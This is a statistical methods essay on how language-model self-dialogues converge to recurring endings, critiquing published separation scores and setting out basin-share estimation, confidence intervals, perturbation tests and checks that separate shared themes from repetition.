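The researchers checked in two ways whether the results depended on the set-up. They gave both speakers the neutral role of "discussant", and the models still ended in different regions. They also ran selected debates three times, and the repeats ended in similar places. The evidence for both findings comes mainly from two-dimensional maps, which exaggerate how distinct the models are.

Ko and Geiping conclude that self-dialogues move toward regions "specific to each model rather than to the topic". This means that one model's self-dialogues should end similarly even when the topics differ, and that different models' self-dialogues should end differently.

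The evidence that a model's debates approach a common ending is mixed. If they do, their spread across topics should shrink. It shrank for three models, to 0.60 of its original value for Gemini Flash, 0.63 for GPT-4o mini and 0.87 for Qwen 3.5. For the other five it grew, by a factor of 1.3 for GPT-4.1 nano, about 1.5 for Grok, Claude Haiku and Nemotron, and 2.6 for Claude Opus. These figures come from topic-centred embeddings, which can make endings look more varied across topics than they are.

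Six of the eight models have the same spread at the first turn, 0.3132. Spreads calculated from different models' replies would be very unlikely to match to four decimal places, so the first turn for these models is probably the fixed opening statement. If so, their trajectories start at the same value because of the setup, and the models could separate as soon as each writes its first reply.

Ko and Geiping also computed the silhouette score with the final turns grouped by topic. It was −0.032, compared with 0.066 for grouping by model, and they take this to mean that endings are organised by model. But they had already subtracted each topic's average, so the topic score should be near or below 0 whatever the original texts were like. A fair comparison of the influence of topic and model would need the raw embeddings.

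### What the separation score measures

For the second part of the conclusion, that different models end in different places, Ko and Geiping use a basin separation score. They first compute the spread of model $A$'s endings, $W_A$, which is the average squared distance between an ending and the centroid $\mu_A$ (the average of all $A$'s endings). They then find the model $B$ whose endings have the smallest average squared distance from $A$'s, and divide:

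$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = \min_{B \neq A} \frac{\text{average of } \|a_i - b_j\|^2}{W_A}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the endings of the two models. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 to mean that the distance from a model's endings to those of the nearest other model is greater than the spread of its own endings.

Every possible set of endings scores at least 1, however. The difference between two endings has three parts:

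$$a_i - b_j = (a_i - \mu_A) - (b_j - \mu_B) + (\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

After squaring this and averaging over all pairs, the products of different parts cancel, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

$$\text{average of } \|a_i - b_j\|^2 = W_A + W_B + \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2$$

Dividing by $W_A$ gives

$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = 1 + \min_{B \neq A} \frac{W_B + \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2}{W_A}$$

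The fraction cannot be negative, so the score cannot fall below 1. If two models had identical sets of endings, both would score 2 when compared with each other.

The score also depends heavily on which model has the wider spread. If $A$'s endings on a number line are −1 and 1, and $B$'s are −0.1 and 0.1, then $B$'s endings lie between $A$'s and the two centroids coincide. The spread is 1 for $A$ and 0.01 for $B$, so $A$ scores 1.01 and $B$ scores 101. Gemini Flash has the highest score in the study partly for this reason. Its endings have the smallest spread, and about two-thirds of the amount by which its score exceeds 1 comes from the spread of its nearest neighbour, GPT-4o mini, rather than from the distance between their centroids.

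The paper's appendix gives two more measures. The centroid score compares the other model's endings with $\mu_A$ instead of with each of $A$'s endings. By the same algebra, it equals the basin separation score minus 1, so it is not independent evidence. Identical sets of endings score 1, and four of the eight models score below 1. The F-ratio is the variation between models divided by the variation within each one. The variation between models is 0.295 in every case, so the ratio ranks models by how tightly their own endings cluster.

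The published figures are still enough for a better test. Subtracting both spreads from the average squared distance leaves the squared distance between the centroids. Dividing this by the sum of the spreads gives a measure that is 0 when the centroids coincide. The last column of the table shows this measure for each model and its nearest neighbour, calculated from the paper's values.

| Model | Spread | Basin separation score | Centroid score | F-ratio | Squared centroid distance / sum of spreads |
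|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.072 | 4.08 | 3.08 | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.138 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 2.14 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.143 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 2.06 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.300 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.312 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Nemotron | 0.375 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.384 | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus | 0.574 | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

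If two models had the same tendencies and differed only by chance, 20 independent endings from each would give a value of about 0.05. Every value in the column is at least five times that, so the two models in each pair seem to differ in their average endings. The column doesn't cover every pair, because models with a small spread tend to score as nearer neighbours, and Gemini Flash is the nearest neighbour of all seven other models. Grok and Nemotron, for example, could end in almost the same place and the table wouldn't show it.

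Two sets can be almost entirely separate even when the value in the last column is below 1. Take two clouds of points, each with a total spread of 1 divided evenly over 100 directions. The standard deviation in each direction is only 0.1, so if the centroids are 0.5 apart, they are five standard deviations apart along the line that joins them, and the clouds hardly overlap. The value in the last column would still be only 0.125. A classifier provides an easier test of overlap. An analyst could train it to recognise the model from endings on 19 topics, test it on the twentieth, and repeat this with each topic left out in turn.

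Such a classifier would probably succeed, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to convergence. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, had written a text. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, and its accuracy stayed high when prompts controlled the length and format of the answers. Even the first few tokens of an answer gave some indication of which model wrote it. Models therefore write recognisably different texts before a conversation has had time to develop. Classifying final turns would show that conversation drives the models apart only if accuracy were higher on those turns than on first replies.

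### When two different models talk to each other

Ko and Geiping's debates between different models address another question, whether two speakers approach each other. For models $A$ and $B$ debating the same topic, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be their endings in self-dialogues, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be their endings when they debate each other. Pair contraction is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\|m_A - m_B\|}{\|s_A - s_B\|}$$

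It is 0 if the two models end as far apart as in their self-dialogues and 1 if they end in the same place. Partnerward pull measures how far $A$ has moved along the line from its own usual ending to $B$'s:

$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A) \cdot (s_B - s_A)}{\|s_B - s_A\|^2}$$

Suppose $A$'s self-dialogues end at (0, 0) and $B$'s at (4, 0), while in the joint debate $A$ ends at (1, 2) and $B$ at (3, 2). The distance between them has fallen from 4 to 2, so the contraction is 50%. Each model has moved a quarter of the way towards the other, so the pull is 0.25 for each. Both have also moved sideways.

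The mean contraction over the 17 pairs was 23.6%. It would have been 44.0% if Ko and Geiping had first averaged each model's endings over all topics, because averaging cancels differences that vary from topic to topic. One pair, Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5, appears twice in the results, once in each order, with contractions of 9.0% and 11.7%. These values are close, which suggests that contraction is fairly repeatable.

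Contraction is good evidence that speakers in one conversation end up closer than speakers in separate conversations, but part of the effect may come from talking about the same thing. In a joint debate on zoos, both speakers may end on breeding programmes, while one self-dialogue ends on breeding programmes and the other on ticket prices. An analyst could estimate how much shared subject matter contributes by comparing two speakers in one self-dialogue with two speakers from separate self-dialogues of the same model.

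Partnerward pull is harder to interpret because it can be positive even when the partner has no influence. If $s_A$, $s_B$ and $m_A$ were three random points from the same cloud in many dimensions, they would form a nearly equilateral triangle. The point closest to $m_A$ on the line from $s_A$ to $s_B$ would be near the midpoint, which gives a pull of about 0.5. The models' average pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, and nearly every individual value lay between 0 and 1. Ko and Geiping take this to mean that models usually move towards their partners, and that Claude Haiku resists while GPT-4.1 nano is easily moved.

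The size of this effect in the debates depends on how much a model's ending varies between repeated runs on the same topic. Replacing $m_A$ with the ending of a second self-dialogue would measure the effect. Ko and Geiping made a similar comparison for sideways movement, using self-dialogues on other topics. The observed value was 0.817, compared with 0.752 for ordinary variation between topics, so very little of the sideways movement came from the partner. They report no such baseline for the pull. In addition, GPT-4.1 nano's average comes from a single partner, GPT-4o mini.

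### Endings that share a manner

Other evidence shows more clearly that the models influence one another. The language model GPT-OSS-20B rated each turn for traits such as agreement, flattery and commentary on the conversation itself. In self-dialogues, Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for such commentary on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.12. Other models commented on the conversation more when they debated Claude Haiku than in self-dialogues. In a debate about banning cell phones, Claude Haiku asked whether the speakers had tested their agreement or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini Flash-Lite praised the observation and began analysing the conversation too.

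The traits also describe each model's separate region. Grok was the most argumentative, with the highest scores for rebuttal and negativity and the lowest for agreement. Nemotron agreed readily and intensely, and in a debate on violent video games it repeated slogans word for word. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash-Lite settled into mutual praise. GPT-4.1 nano kept producing near-identical paraphrases of one statement about students and responsible citizenship. In many of these examples the topic is still recognisable, but the model's way of handling it recurs. The endings therefore resemble the reference case of a shared manner more than that of a shared theme.

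Between the first and last few turns, agreement rose for all six models in the paper's detailed breakdown. Average agreement went from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Grok's went from −0.12 to 0.36. The share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%. The rise in agreement is notable because the speakers began with opposing instructions, although the instruction to be thoughtful may have encouraged it. The basin separation score measures only differences between models, so it could not have detected this shared trend.

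Two speakers' embeddings can be close even when the speakers disagree on the topic. To track stance separately, Ko and Geiping had each model rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn. In debates involving Gemini or GPT models, when the two sides' embeddings came close together, their stances usually softened as well. The embeddings of Grok's two sides also came close together, but their stances remained opposed.

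The embedding model may be partly responsible. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil point out in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* that sentence encoders group texts by topic but struggle to separate opposite opinions on it. Ko and Geiping's second embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, is one of these encoders, so repeating the analysis with it could not settle the question. The model card *Stance-Aware Sentence Transformers for Opinion Mining* describes a version of all-mpnet-base-v2 further trained on arguments for and against controversial topics. If Grok's two sides moved apart in that version while Gemini's stayed together, the original closeness of Grok's sides would have reflected their shared topic and way of arguing rather than agreement.

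## Estimating how many starting points lead to the same ending

After labelling the endings, an analyst can estimate each ending's basin share, which is the proportion of runs that reach it. Researchers who study power grids, rainforests and the climate estimate the same kind of quantity, called basin stability.

### Basin stability

When a system has many variables, the shape of a basin is usually too complicated to calculate. Menck and colleagues therefore proposed estimating only its volume in 2013. According to *Ambient Forcing* (2022), a paper on power grids, the volume is easier to determine and indicates how likely the system is to return to its normal state after a disturbance. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) describes how to estimate it by drawing random starting states from a chosen "reference subset" of all possible states, simulating the system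 from each, and calculating the fraction that approaches the attractor.

In a self-dialogue, the seed takes the place of the starting state, and each seed $s$ has some probability $p_s$ of leading to the ending. If $w_s$ is the probability of drawing seed $s$, the basin share is

$$\beta = \sum_s w_s\, p_s$$

If the analyst draws the seeds with these probabilities, the estimate is the fraction of runs that reach the ending.

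The result depends on the choice of seeds as much as on the model. Under repeated squaring, every number between −1 and 1 leads to 0, but the share changes with the range from which we draw the starting numbers:

| Starting numbers drawn evenly from | Share that approaches 0 |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1.0 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.1 |

*Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), a study of linked tipping points in the climate, requires the starting conditions to cover their space "well and uniformly" and uses several billion simulations to achieve this. Texts have no obvious even distribution. Suppose 90% of runs from greetings end in mutual thanks, but only 10% of runs from practical tasks do. The share of all runs that end this way is 30% with 10 greetings and 30 tasks as seeds, and 70% with 30 greetings and 10 tasks. A study should therefore state where its seeds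 came from, such as the first messages in a public collection of chats, and give the share for each kind of seed, so that readers can work out the share for any other mixture.

The estimated share also depends on the length of the runs. Suppose we draw starting numbers evenly between 0 and 1, square each one repeatedly, and count a sequence as having arrived once it falls below 0.1. The share that has arrived is 0.32 after one squaring, 0.75 after three and 0.93 after five, although every sequence arrives eventually. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) calls such a share finite-time basin stability. In its example, the finite-time values approached the long-run value of 0.987 only beyond a certain time. An analyst can plot the share of self-dialogues that have reached the ending against the turn number. If the curve is still rising at turn 30, the share at that turn is a poor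 estimate of the share in longer conversations.

Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, tested the method on basins with difficult shapes. The estimates remained meaningful when the boundary between basins was fractal, meaning it had finer detail at every smaller scale. The method reached its limits with riddled basins, where starting points that lead elsewhere lie arbitrarily close to every point in the basin. Seeds could behave similarly if changing one word of an opening often changed the ending. The average share would still be meaningful, but the result for one seed would not predict the result for a close paraphrase. An analyst can test for this by including two wordings of each seed.

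### Intervals for small samples

Conversations take far more computation to generate than simple simulations, so studies of self-dialogues often have only 5 to 200 runs per model. With so few runs, the usual 95% interval for a share, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, works badly when the share is near 0 or 1. If all 5 runs reach the ending, for example, the interval has zero width, even though five runs can't show that the share is exactly 1.

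The Wilson interval avoids this by collecting every value of the true share that is reasonably compatible with the result:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Runs that reach the ending | Familiar interval | Wilson interval |
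|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.77 to 1.03 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran five self-dialogues per model. Even if all five of a model's runs reached the bliss state, the true share of runs that reach it from that opening could be as low as 0.57. Maiti and colleagues found that 35 of 50 runs looped, which gives an interval from 0.56 to 0.81 for the true share.

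These intervals assume that the analyst chose the ending before looking at the data. Suppose each run is equally likely to reach any of ten endings. In 20 runs, the most frequent ending will appear about four times on average, so an analyst who picks that ending afterwards will report a share of about 0.2 when the true value is 0.1. Using half of the runs to define the endings and the other half to measure their shares removes this bias.

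### Repeated runs from one seed

The Wilson interval also assumes that the runs are independent. Runs from one seed tend to end alike, so ten of them provide less information about other seeds than ten runs from ten seeds. For $m$ runs from each seed and a within-seed correlation $\rho$, the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The correlation is 1 if each seed either always or never leads to the ending, and 0 if every seed is equally likely to lead to it. It is about 0.5 if half the seeds lead to the ending in 85% of their runs and the other half in 15%.

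Twenty seeds with ten runs each give 200 runs. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only 200/5.5, or about 36 independent runs. If 180 of the 200 reach the ending, the Wilson interval based on 36 runs is 0.76 to 0.96, more than twice as wide as the interval from 0.85 to 0.93 above. Raising the number of runs per seed hardly helps, because even 100 runs from each of the 20 seeds would be worth only about 40. The same 200 runs go much further when spread over more seeds:

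| Seeds | Runs per seed | Effective number of runs at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 133 |
| 20 | 10 | 36 |
| 4 | 50 | 8 |

One run per seed gives the most precise share, but it leaves the correlation unknown. Two runs per seed are enough to estimate it. For an ending that each run either reaches or misses, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{how often two runs from the same seed disagree}}{\text{how often two runs from different seeds disagree}}$$

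If runs from the same seed disagree 25% of the time and runs from different seeds 50% of the time, the correlation is 0.5.

The correction is needed only when a study generalises to seeds it did not use. For a claim about just the 20 tested seeds, the 200 runs are ten separate samples from each seed.

Seeds can also be related, because Kaplanski wrote them in families, such as philosophical, practical and emotional prompts. Each of the main single-speaker loops used 15 families of 30 seeds, with three runs per seed, or 1,350 runs. The main dialogue experiment used five families of 30 seeds, also with three runs per seed, or 450 runs. For some results, Kaplanski computed intervals by resampling whole families, to account for similarity among seeds in the same family. But with only five families, even this method gives a rough interval, and the 450 runs may provide limited information about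 a sixth kind of prompt.

### Endings that no run has reached

*Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) uses random starting points to count a system's stable solutions and measure the size of each basin. But a sample can miss small basins. Fifty independent runs have a 61% chance of missing an ending that 1% of starting points lead to.

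The Good–Turing estimate gives the total share of all the endings that have not appeared yet:

$$\text{unseen share} \approx \frac{\text{number of endings seen exactly once}}{\text{number of runs}}$$

Suppose 50 runs produce seven endings. One occurs 30 times, one 11 times, one 5 times, and four occur once each. The estimated chance that the next run will reach a new ending is 4/50, or roughly 8%. This is because any of the 50 runs could have come last, and for four of them the ending would have been new.

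The estimate is imprecise because so few endings occurred only once. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the endings. If "gratitude for the conversation" and "gratitude for each other" count as separate endings, more endings will occur only once.

By the rule of three, if a particular ending does not occur in $n$ independent runs, its true share is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If the share were larger, the chance of missing that ending in every run would be less than 5%. The limit is 6% after 50 runs and 1.5% after 200. The rule is too loose for very small samples. After five runs it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

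The rule of three is also useful when every run reaches the same ending. Good–Turing then gives an unseen share of 0, because no ending occurs exactly once. But under the rule of three, up to 6% of runs could still end somewhere else after 50 out of 50 have agreed.

Both methods need adjusting when several runs share a seed. If one seed leads to a rare ending in all ten of its runs, that ending looks common even though only one seed produced it. The analyst can count seeds instead of runs. If six endings each appear under only one of 20 seeds, the next seed should add about 6/20 = 0.3 new endings on average.

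### Two undisturbed runs from one seed

The stochastic floor is the rate at which two undisturbed runs from the same seed end in different clusters. Kaplanski measured it by running each seed twice with the same settings. In the main experiment, gpt-4o-mini continued its own text for 30 steps with only the last 12,000 characters as context. The two runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time.

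If a run from a given seed reaches ending $k$ with probability $p_k$, two runs agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, so

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

With two endings, a floor of 35% corresponds to a split of about 77% to 23%, because 0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.65. More than three-quarters of a seed's runs can therefore reach the same ending even though about a third of pairs end differently.

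Other patterns also give an average floor of 35%, for example if 30% of the seeds always lead to one ending and each of the others leads to two endings equally often. Measuring the split for a particular seed requires repeated runs of that seed. The floor also rises with the number of categories, since two runs that end on opposite sides of a cluster boundary count as different even if they are close together. The highest possible floor is 50% with two categories and about 92% with twelve.

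Kaplanski's 35% comes from one model continuing its own text, so a study of self-dialogues has to measure for itself how often endings change when the same seed is rerun. Without that baseline, a researcher who rewords the seed and finds that 40% of the endings change could mistake sampling noise for an effect of the wording.

### Moving after a disturbance and staying moved

A basin share describes where runs from fresh seeds end up, while a disturbance test checks whether a run that has already settled returns to the same state after being disturbed. Researchers studying power grids often disturb one node and leave the others at their normal values. The equivalent for a conversation is to insert one passage and leave the rest of the transcript unchanged.

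Kaplanski added such a third run to each pair of undisturbed ones. At a fixed step it received between 5 and 400 tokens of text, taken from the late output of a different run of the same kind of loop. The comparison yields several rates:

- *Raw switching* is how often the disturbed run ends in a different cluster from an undisturbed run.
- *Net switching* is raw switching minus the stochastic floor.
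- *Lasting departure* is how often the run changes cluster at the insertion and is outside its original cluster at the end.
- *Lasting arrival* is how often the run changes cluster at the insertion and is still in that same new cluster at the end.

The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the switching rate is raw or net. About 40 tokens, or two sentences, brought raw switching to 50%, but 35% of undisturbed pairs differ anyway, so the net effect was only 15 percentage points. Raw switching levelled off near 67%, and net switching never exceeded 32 points.

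Lasting changes were even rarer in this loop, where the inserted text usually dropped out of memory within 10 to 15 steps. Kaplanski therefore repeated the test with longer insertions and a loop that kept the whole transcript.

| What the model could see | Tokens inserted | Lasting departure | Lasting arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 | 36% | 16% |
| Whole transcript | 1,500 | 74–79% | 51% |
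| Whole transcript | 2,000 | 74–79% | 32% |
| Whole transcript | 3,000 | 74–79% | 41% |

Memory clearly matters, although the last three rows also have larger insertions. At 400 tokens, the rate of lasting departure was 51% with the whole transcript (100 runs, Wilson interval 41% to 61%), compared with 36% with limited memory. Chat models in self-dialogues usually see the whole transcript, so the lower rows are closer to their situation.

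Both the content and the length of the insertion mattered. With the whole transcript in view, the rate of lasting departure was 54–58% when the insertion repeated one passage and 74–79% when it joined different passages.

The 16% in the first row comes from judging runs by their last 4,000 characters. Judging them by their latest output alone gives 27%, as the comparison of text windows found. Part of the difference arises because a run's final cluster has to match the one recorded immediately after the insertion. At that point, the window may contain mostly inserted text, so the cluster describes that text more than the model's own writing. When the inserted text scrolls out of the window, the run can appear to leave a cluster it never really joined. Kaplanski attributes about half of the odd drop in lasting arrival between 1,500 and 2,000 tokens to this timing. Recording the new cluster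 a few steps after the insertion would give the model time to respond.

Much of the remaining drop disappeared when the runs continued for another 50 steps. With the original clusters, the three rates became 53%, 46% and 46%. The paper also gives 15% for all three after the extension, apparently calculated with redrawn clusters. If so, redrawing the clusters changes the rate by more than any difference between insertion sizes.

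The lasting rates also need their own baseline, because an undisturbed run may happen to change cluster at the same step and stay there. Computing both rates on the undisturbed runs, at the step of the insertion in the paired run, would show how much of the 16% or 36% is ordinary drift.

In loops where each output replaces the previous text, an inserted passage becomes the entire state. The usual procedure therefore effectively restarts the run from a new seed instead of testing its response to a disturbance, and nearly all these runs switched. When the model saw the passage for one step but the loop kept the model's own output as its state, switching fell to 12–32%.

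Kaplanski also disturbed a dialogue between a curious user and a helpful assistant. Raw switching was 62% after an off-topic insertion of only five tokens. This is weak evidence that dialogues are very easy to redirect, because larger insertions had no greater effect and the figure means little without the floor for the same dialogue. If undisturbed dialogues disagree 60% of the time, the five tokens had almost no effect.

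### One Claude model at 5% and 98%

Anthropic has repeated its Claude Opus 4 experiment with later models. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic said that similar behaviour occurs in the company's other models, "to varying degrees". *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the experiment in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for several of these models. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, with differently worded invitations such as "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

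| Model | Most common topic | Approximate share | Wilson interval for 200 independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consciousness | 72% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | consciousness | 35% | 0.29 to 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | performativity | 46% | 0.39 to 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself | 50% | 0.43 to 0.57 |

"Performativity" presumably means talk about whether the speakers are only performing. The intervals apply only to runs that start from invitations of this kind. They may be too narrow even for those, since runs that start from the same wording are likely to resemble one another.

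The figure for Claude Opus 4 is surprisingly low, given that Anthropic's first report on the same model found that 90–100% of interactions soon turned to consciousness or the instances' own existence. The gap is probably mostly due to how conversations were counted. A conversation that turns to consciousness and then moves on to gratitude and silence counts towards the earlier figure, but its main topic may be something else. The wording of the invitations may also have contributed. Measuring the share of runs that *end* on consciousness would require labels for the last turns alone, which neither figure uses.

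Korpman changed the set-up instead of the counting rule. His post on the forum LessWrong, *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026), compares conversations between two instances with monologues by a single instance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5% for spiritual behaviour in conversations and 98% in monologues. Korpman reports similar results for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and models from other developers. In newer Claude models, the behaviour had largely disappeared from monologues as well, with scores of 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8.

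Sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap for Opus 4.5. Even with 20 runs in each setting, results of 1 of 20 and 19 of 20 would give Wilson intervals of 0.01 to 0.24 and 0.76 to 0.99. With 200 runs in each, the intervals would be 0.03 to 0.09 and 0.95 to 0.99.

The scoring rule could have a much larger effect. Suppose each of 30 turns has an independent 10% chance of containing a spiritual phrase. Then 96% of runs contain at least one, but only 10% of last turns do. The comparison between settings is therefore sound only if both are scored by the same rule on the same amount of text. Scoring only the last few turns would bring the measure closer to a basin share. Low scores are also sensitive to mistakes. A scorer who wrongly marks 3% of ordinary monologues as spiritual would produce nearly all of the 3.5% for Opus 4.8. Readers who don't know which setting a text came from could check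 a sample of the labels.

Korpman could still raise the scores with other monologue prompts, including one that offered a menu of topics. If such a menu lists spirituality, a run that chooses it starts with that theme instead of reaching it from another topic, so it should not count towards convergence from unrelated seeds.

If the scoring was consistent, Korpman is right that Anthropic's experiment measures one setting and not a model's overall tendency. Someone who saw only the 5% figure would conclude that Opus 4.5 had lost the theme, while the 98% figure alone would suggest that almost nothing else attracts it. Their average, 51.5%, describes neither setting. The second speaker helps produce the trajectory, so removing it can change the basins even though the model's weights stay the same.

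Competition between endings could also produce such a gap. The shares of all endings add up to 1, so a theme's share can fall because more runs settle on another theme first. If two instances of a model soon start discussing their own conversation and keep doing so, few runs will turn to spiritual themes, even if the model would readily do so alone. An analyst who follows one theme across models should therefore measure the shares of all endings in each setting and report them.

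## Telling a shared theme from mere repetition

Each family of measures gives its own pattern of readings for the six reference cases. The table lists the expected readings for the late turns of a run, and its last two rows compare runs from different seeds.

| Measure | Private loop | Shared loop | Fixed subject | Shared theme | Shared manner | Wandering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step distance | near 0 | near 0 | small | small | small | large |
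| Variety of wording | low | low | high | high | fairly high | high |
| Variety of meaning | low | low | low | low | low | high |
| Recurrence in words | high | high | low | low | some | low |
| Recurrence in embeddings | high | high | high | high | high | low |
| Entropy of endings | high | near 0 | high | low | high by subject, low by manner | high |
| Distance between endings | large | near 0 | large | small | large, but small after subtracting each seed's average | large |

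The first five rows describe single runs, and in those rows the two kinds of loop have the same entries, as do the fixed subject and the shared theme.

No measure of a single run can show whether a model keeps to any subject it is given or ends up on the same subject whatever it is given. Either kind of model could produce thirty turns about bread in fresh sentences. Telling them apart requires a second run with a different starting subject.

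A run that leaves its opening subject and settles on another is better evidence of convergence than one that stays on its opening subject, since the new subject did not come from the seed. But the next run may settle on a different subject. Lopez-Sola and colleagues started all five of their Grok 4.3 dialogues with "Hello!", and each went in a different direction. One moved from how ideas spread between disciplines to an invented lawsuit over a flood, and stayed on the lawsuit.

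Evidence for a thematic attractor therefore has to meet three conditions. Conversations seeded with unrelated subjects must end alike, which rules out private loops, fixed subjects and wandering. The wording of those endings must still vary, which rules out a shared loop. Readers must also be able to name the subject the endings share, which rules out a shared manner.

Published studies test the first condition least often. Lopez-Sola and colleagues varied the opening in a side experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash, keeping the instructions the same. All five dialogues that began with "Hello!" reached the bliss state, but none of the three that began with an arithmetic problem did. The Wilson intervals for these rates are 0.57 to 1.00 and 0.00 to 0.56, so even these few runs suggest that the opening matters. But an arithmetic problem also gives the models a task, so an opening on an unrelated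 subject with no task would be a fairer test of how widely the theme occurs.

### Seven tests for endings that look alike

The following tests check whether similar endings meet the three conditions. The quick mechanical tests come first because the later ones work better on text without the repetition.

The first step is to delete every turn that exactly or nearly repeats an earlier turn in the same run, then measure the distance between endings again. A turn might count as a near repeat if more than half of its three-word sequences occur in one earlier turn. For example, suppose one run discusses bread and another discusses tides until turn 20, and then both exchange the same star emoji for ten turns. Their last five turns are identical, so the distance between their average endings is 0. After the deletion, each run's last five turns are four about its own subject and one star. If the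 embeddings of bread, tides and the star are at right angles, the distance is now 0.94. A rise like this means the runs shared only a loop, whereas a distance that stays small means they had more in common than the repeated turns.

This test can miss templates. In the flood dialogue, turn after turn begins "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch the" and goes on to a new hearing, order or appeal. The rule above would keep these turns because most of their text is new. Deleting only the repeated phrase leaves a series of events in one lawsuit, so that run had a subject as well as a repeated phrase, though other runs did not share that subject.

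The next step is to cut each run just before its first loop and compare the remaining turns across seeds. If these are already alike, the runs shared a theme before they began looping. If they are still about different topics, such as bread and tides, the runs shared only the loop. The test needs enough text before the cut, so it is inconclusive for a run that starts looping at turn 3.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a version of this test. A language model assigned each transcript to one of six phases, the last of which, "symbolic compression", is defined by terse prose and repeated tokens. Because conversations winding down into farewells look similar, a second model classified overlapping windows of 14 messages, each starting two messages after the previous one. A run kept the "symbolic compression" label only if at least four consecutive windows, spanning 20 messages, had reached the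 fourth phase or later before the final block of identical messages. But the fourth phase is the emergence of gratitude, so a long exchange of thanks that ends in a repeated goodbye could still count as bliss. Requiring at least the fifth phase, spiritual or meditative language, would exclude such exchanges.

The third test removes farewells, thanks and compliments. Two polite assistants with nothing left to discuss will say goodbye whatever they discussed before, so these courtesies are poor evidence of a theme. If the remaining text of the endings is no more similar than unrelated turns, the runs shared only closing courtesies. In a debate on school uniforms that Ko and Geiping describe, the late turns are mostly variations on one compliment, so the test would remove most of their text. When the proposed theme is gratitude itself, removing thanks assumes that it is only a courtesy, which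 is what the test should determine. An analyst can instead check whether ordinary chats of the same length end with as much thanks.

Very short texts can have similar embeddings whatever they are about, so a similarity measurement needs to control for turn length. The right comparison for endings of about five words is five-word turns from unrelated conversations. If the endings are no closer to one another than those turns are, their similarity may come from length alone. Cutting long turns to their first five words is a worse control because those words are mostly stock openings.

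The fifth test is to repeat the comparison with an embedding model from a different family. If the endings are close under only one of the models, the result is unreliable until readers have checked the texts.

The sixth test separates theme from manner by splitting the words of each ending into two lists. One contains nouns, names and main verbs, which convey most of the subject. The other contains function words such as "if", "we" and "could", which, together with the formatting, convey more of the manner. For example, "If we bake on Friday, we could sell twelve loaves" and "If we dig on Monday, we could finish two walls" have the same sentence structure but are about different subjects. Word counts suit this comparison better than embeddings because embedding models are designed for whole sentences. The baseline is the model's first turns, as it is for distances between endings.

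| | Subject words closer than in the first turns | Subject words no closer |
|---|---|---|
| Function words closer than in the first turns | shared theme and manner | shared manner |
| Function words no closer | shared theme | neither |

Finally, people should label a sample of endings without knowing the seed, the model or the theme the analyst expects. Each excerpt should stop before any loop begins, and the sample should include some first turns and passages from other conversations so that the labelers can't assume everything belongs together. If they give the same label to endings from most seeds, the endings share a theme. If they name the subject of each run's seed, the endings are similar in manner, not subject. If they can't name a subject at all, the similarity may come from style or from text that has broken down.

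Agreement between readers needs a correction for chance, especially when one label is common. Suppose two readers each label 85% of endings "gratitude" and the rest "other", and they agree on 90% of endings. They would agree on 74.5% of endings by chance (0.85² + 0.15²). Their kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) = 0.61, which is decent but less impressive than the raw 90%.

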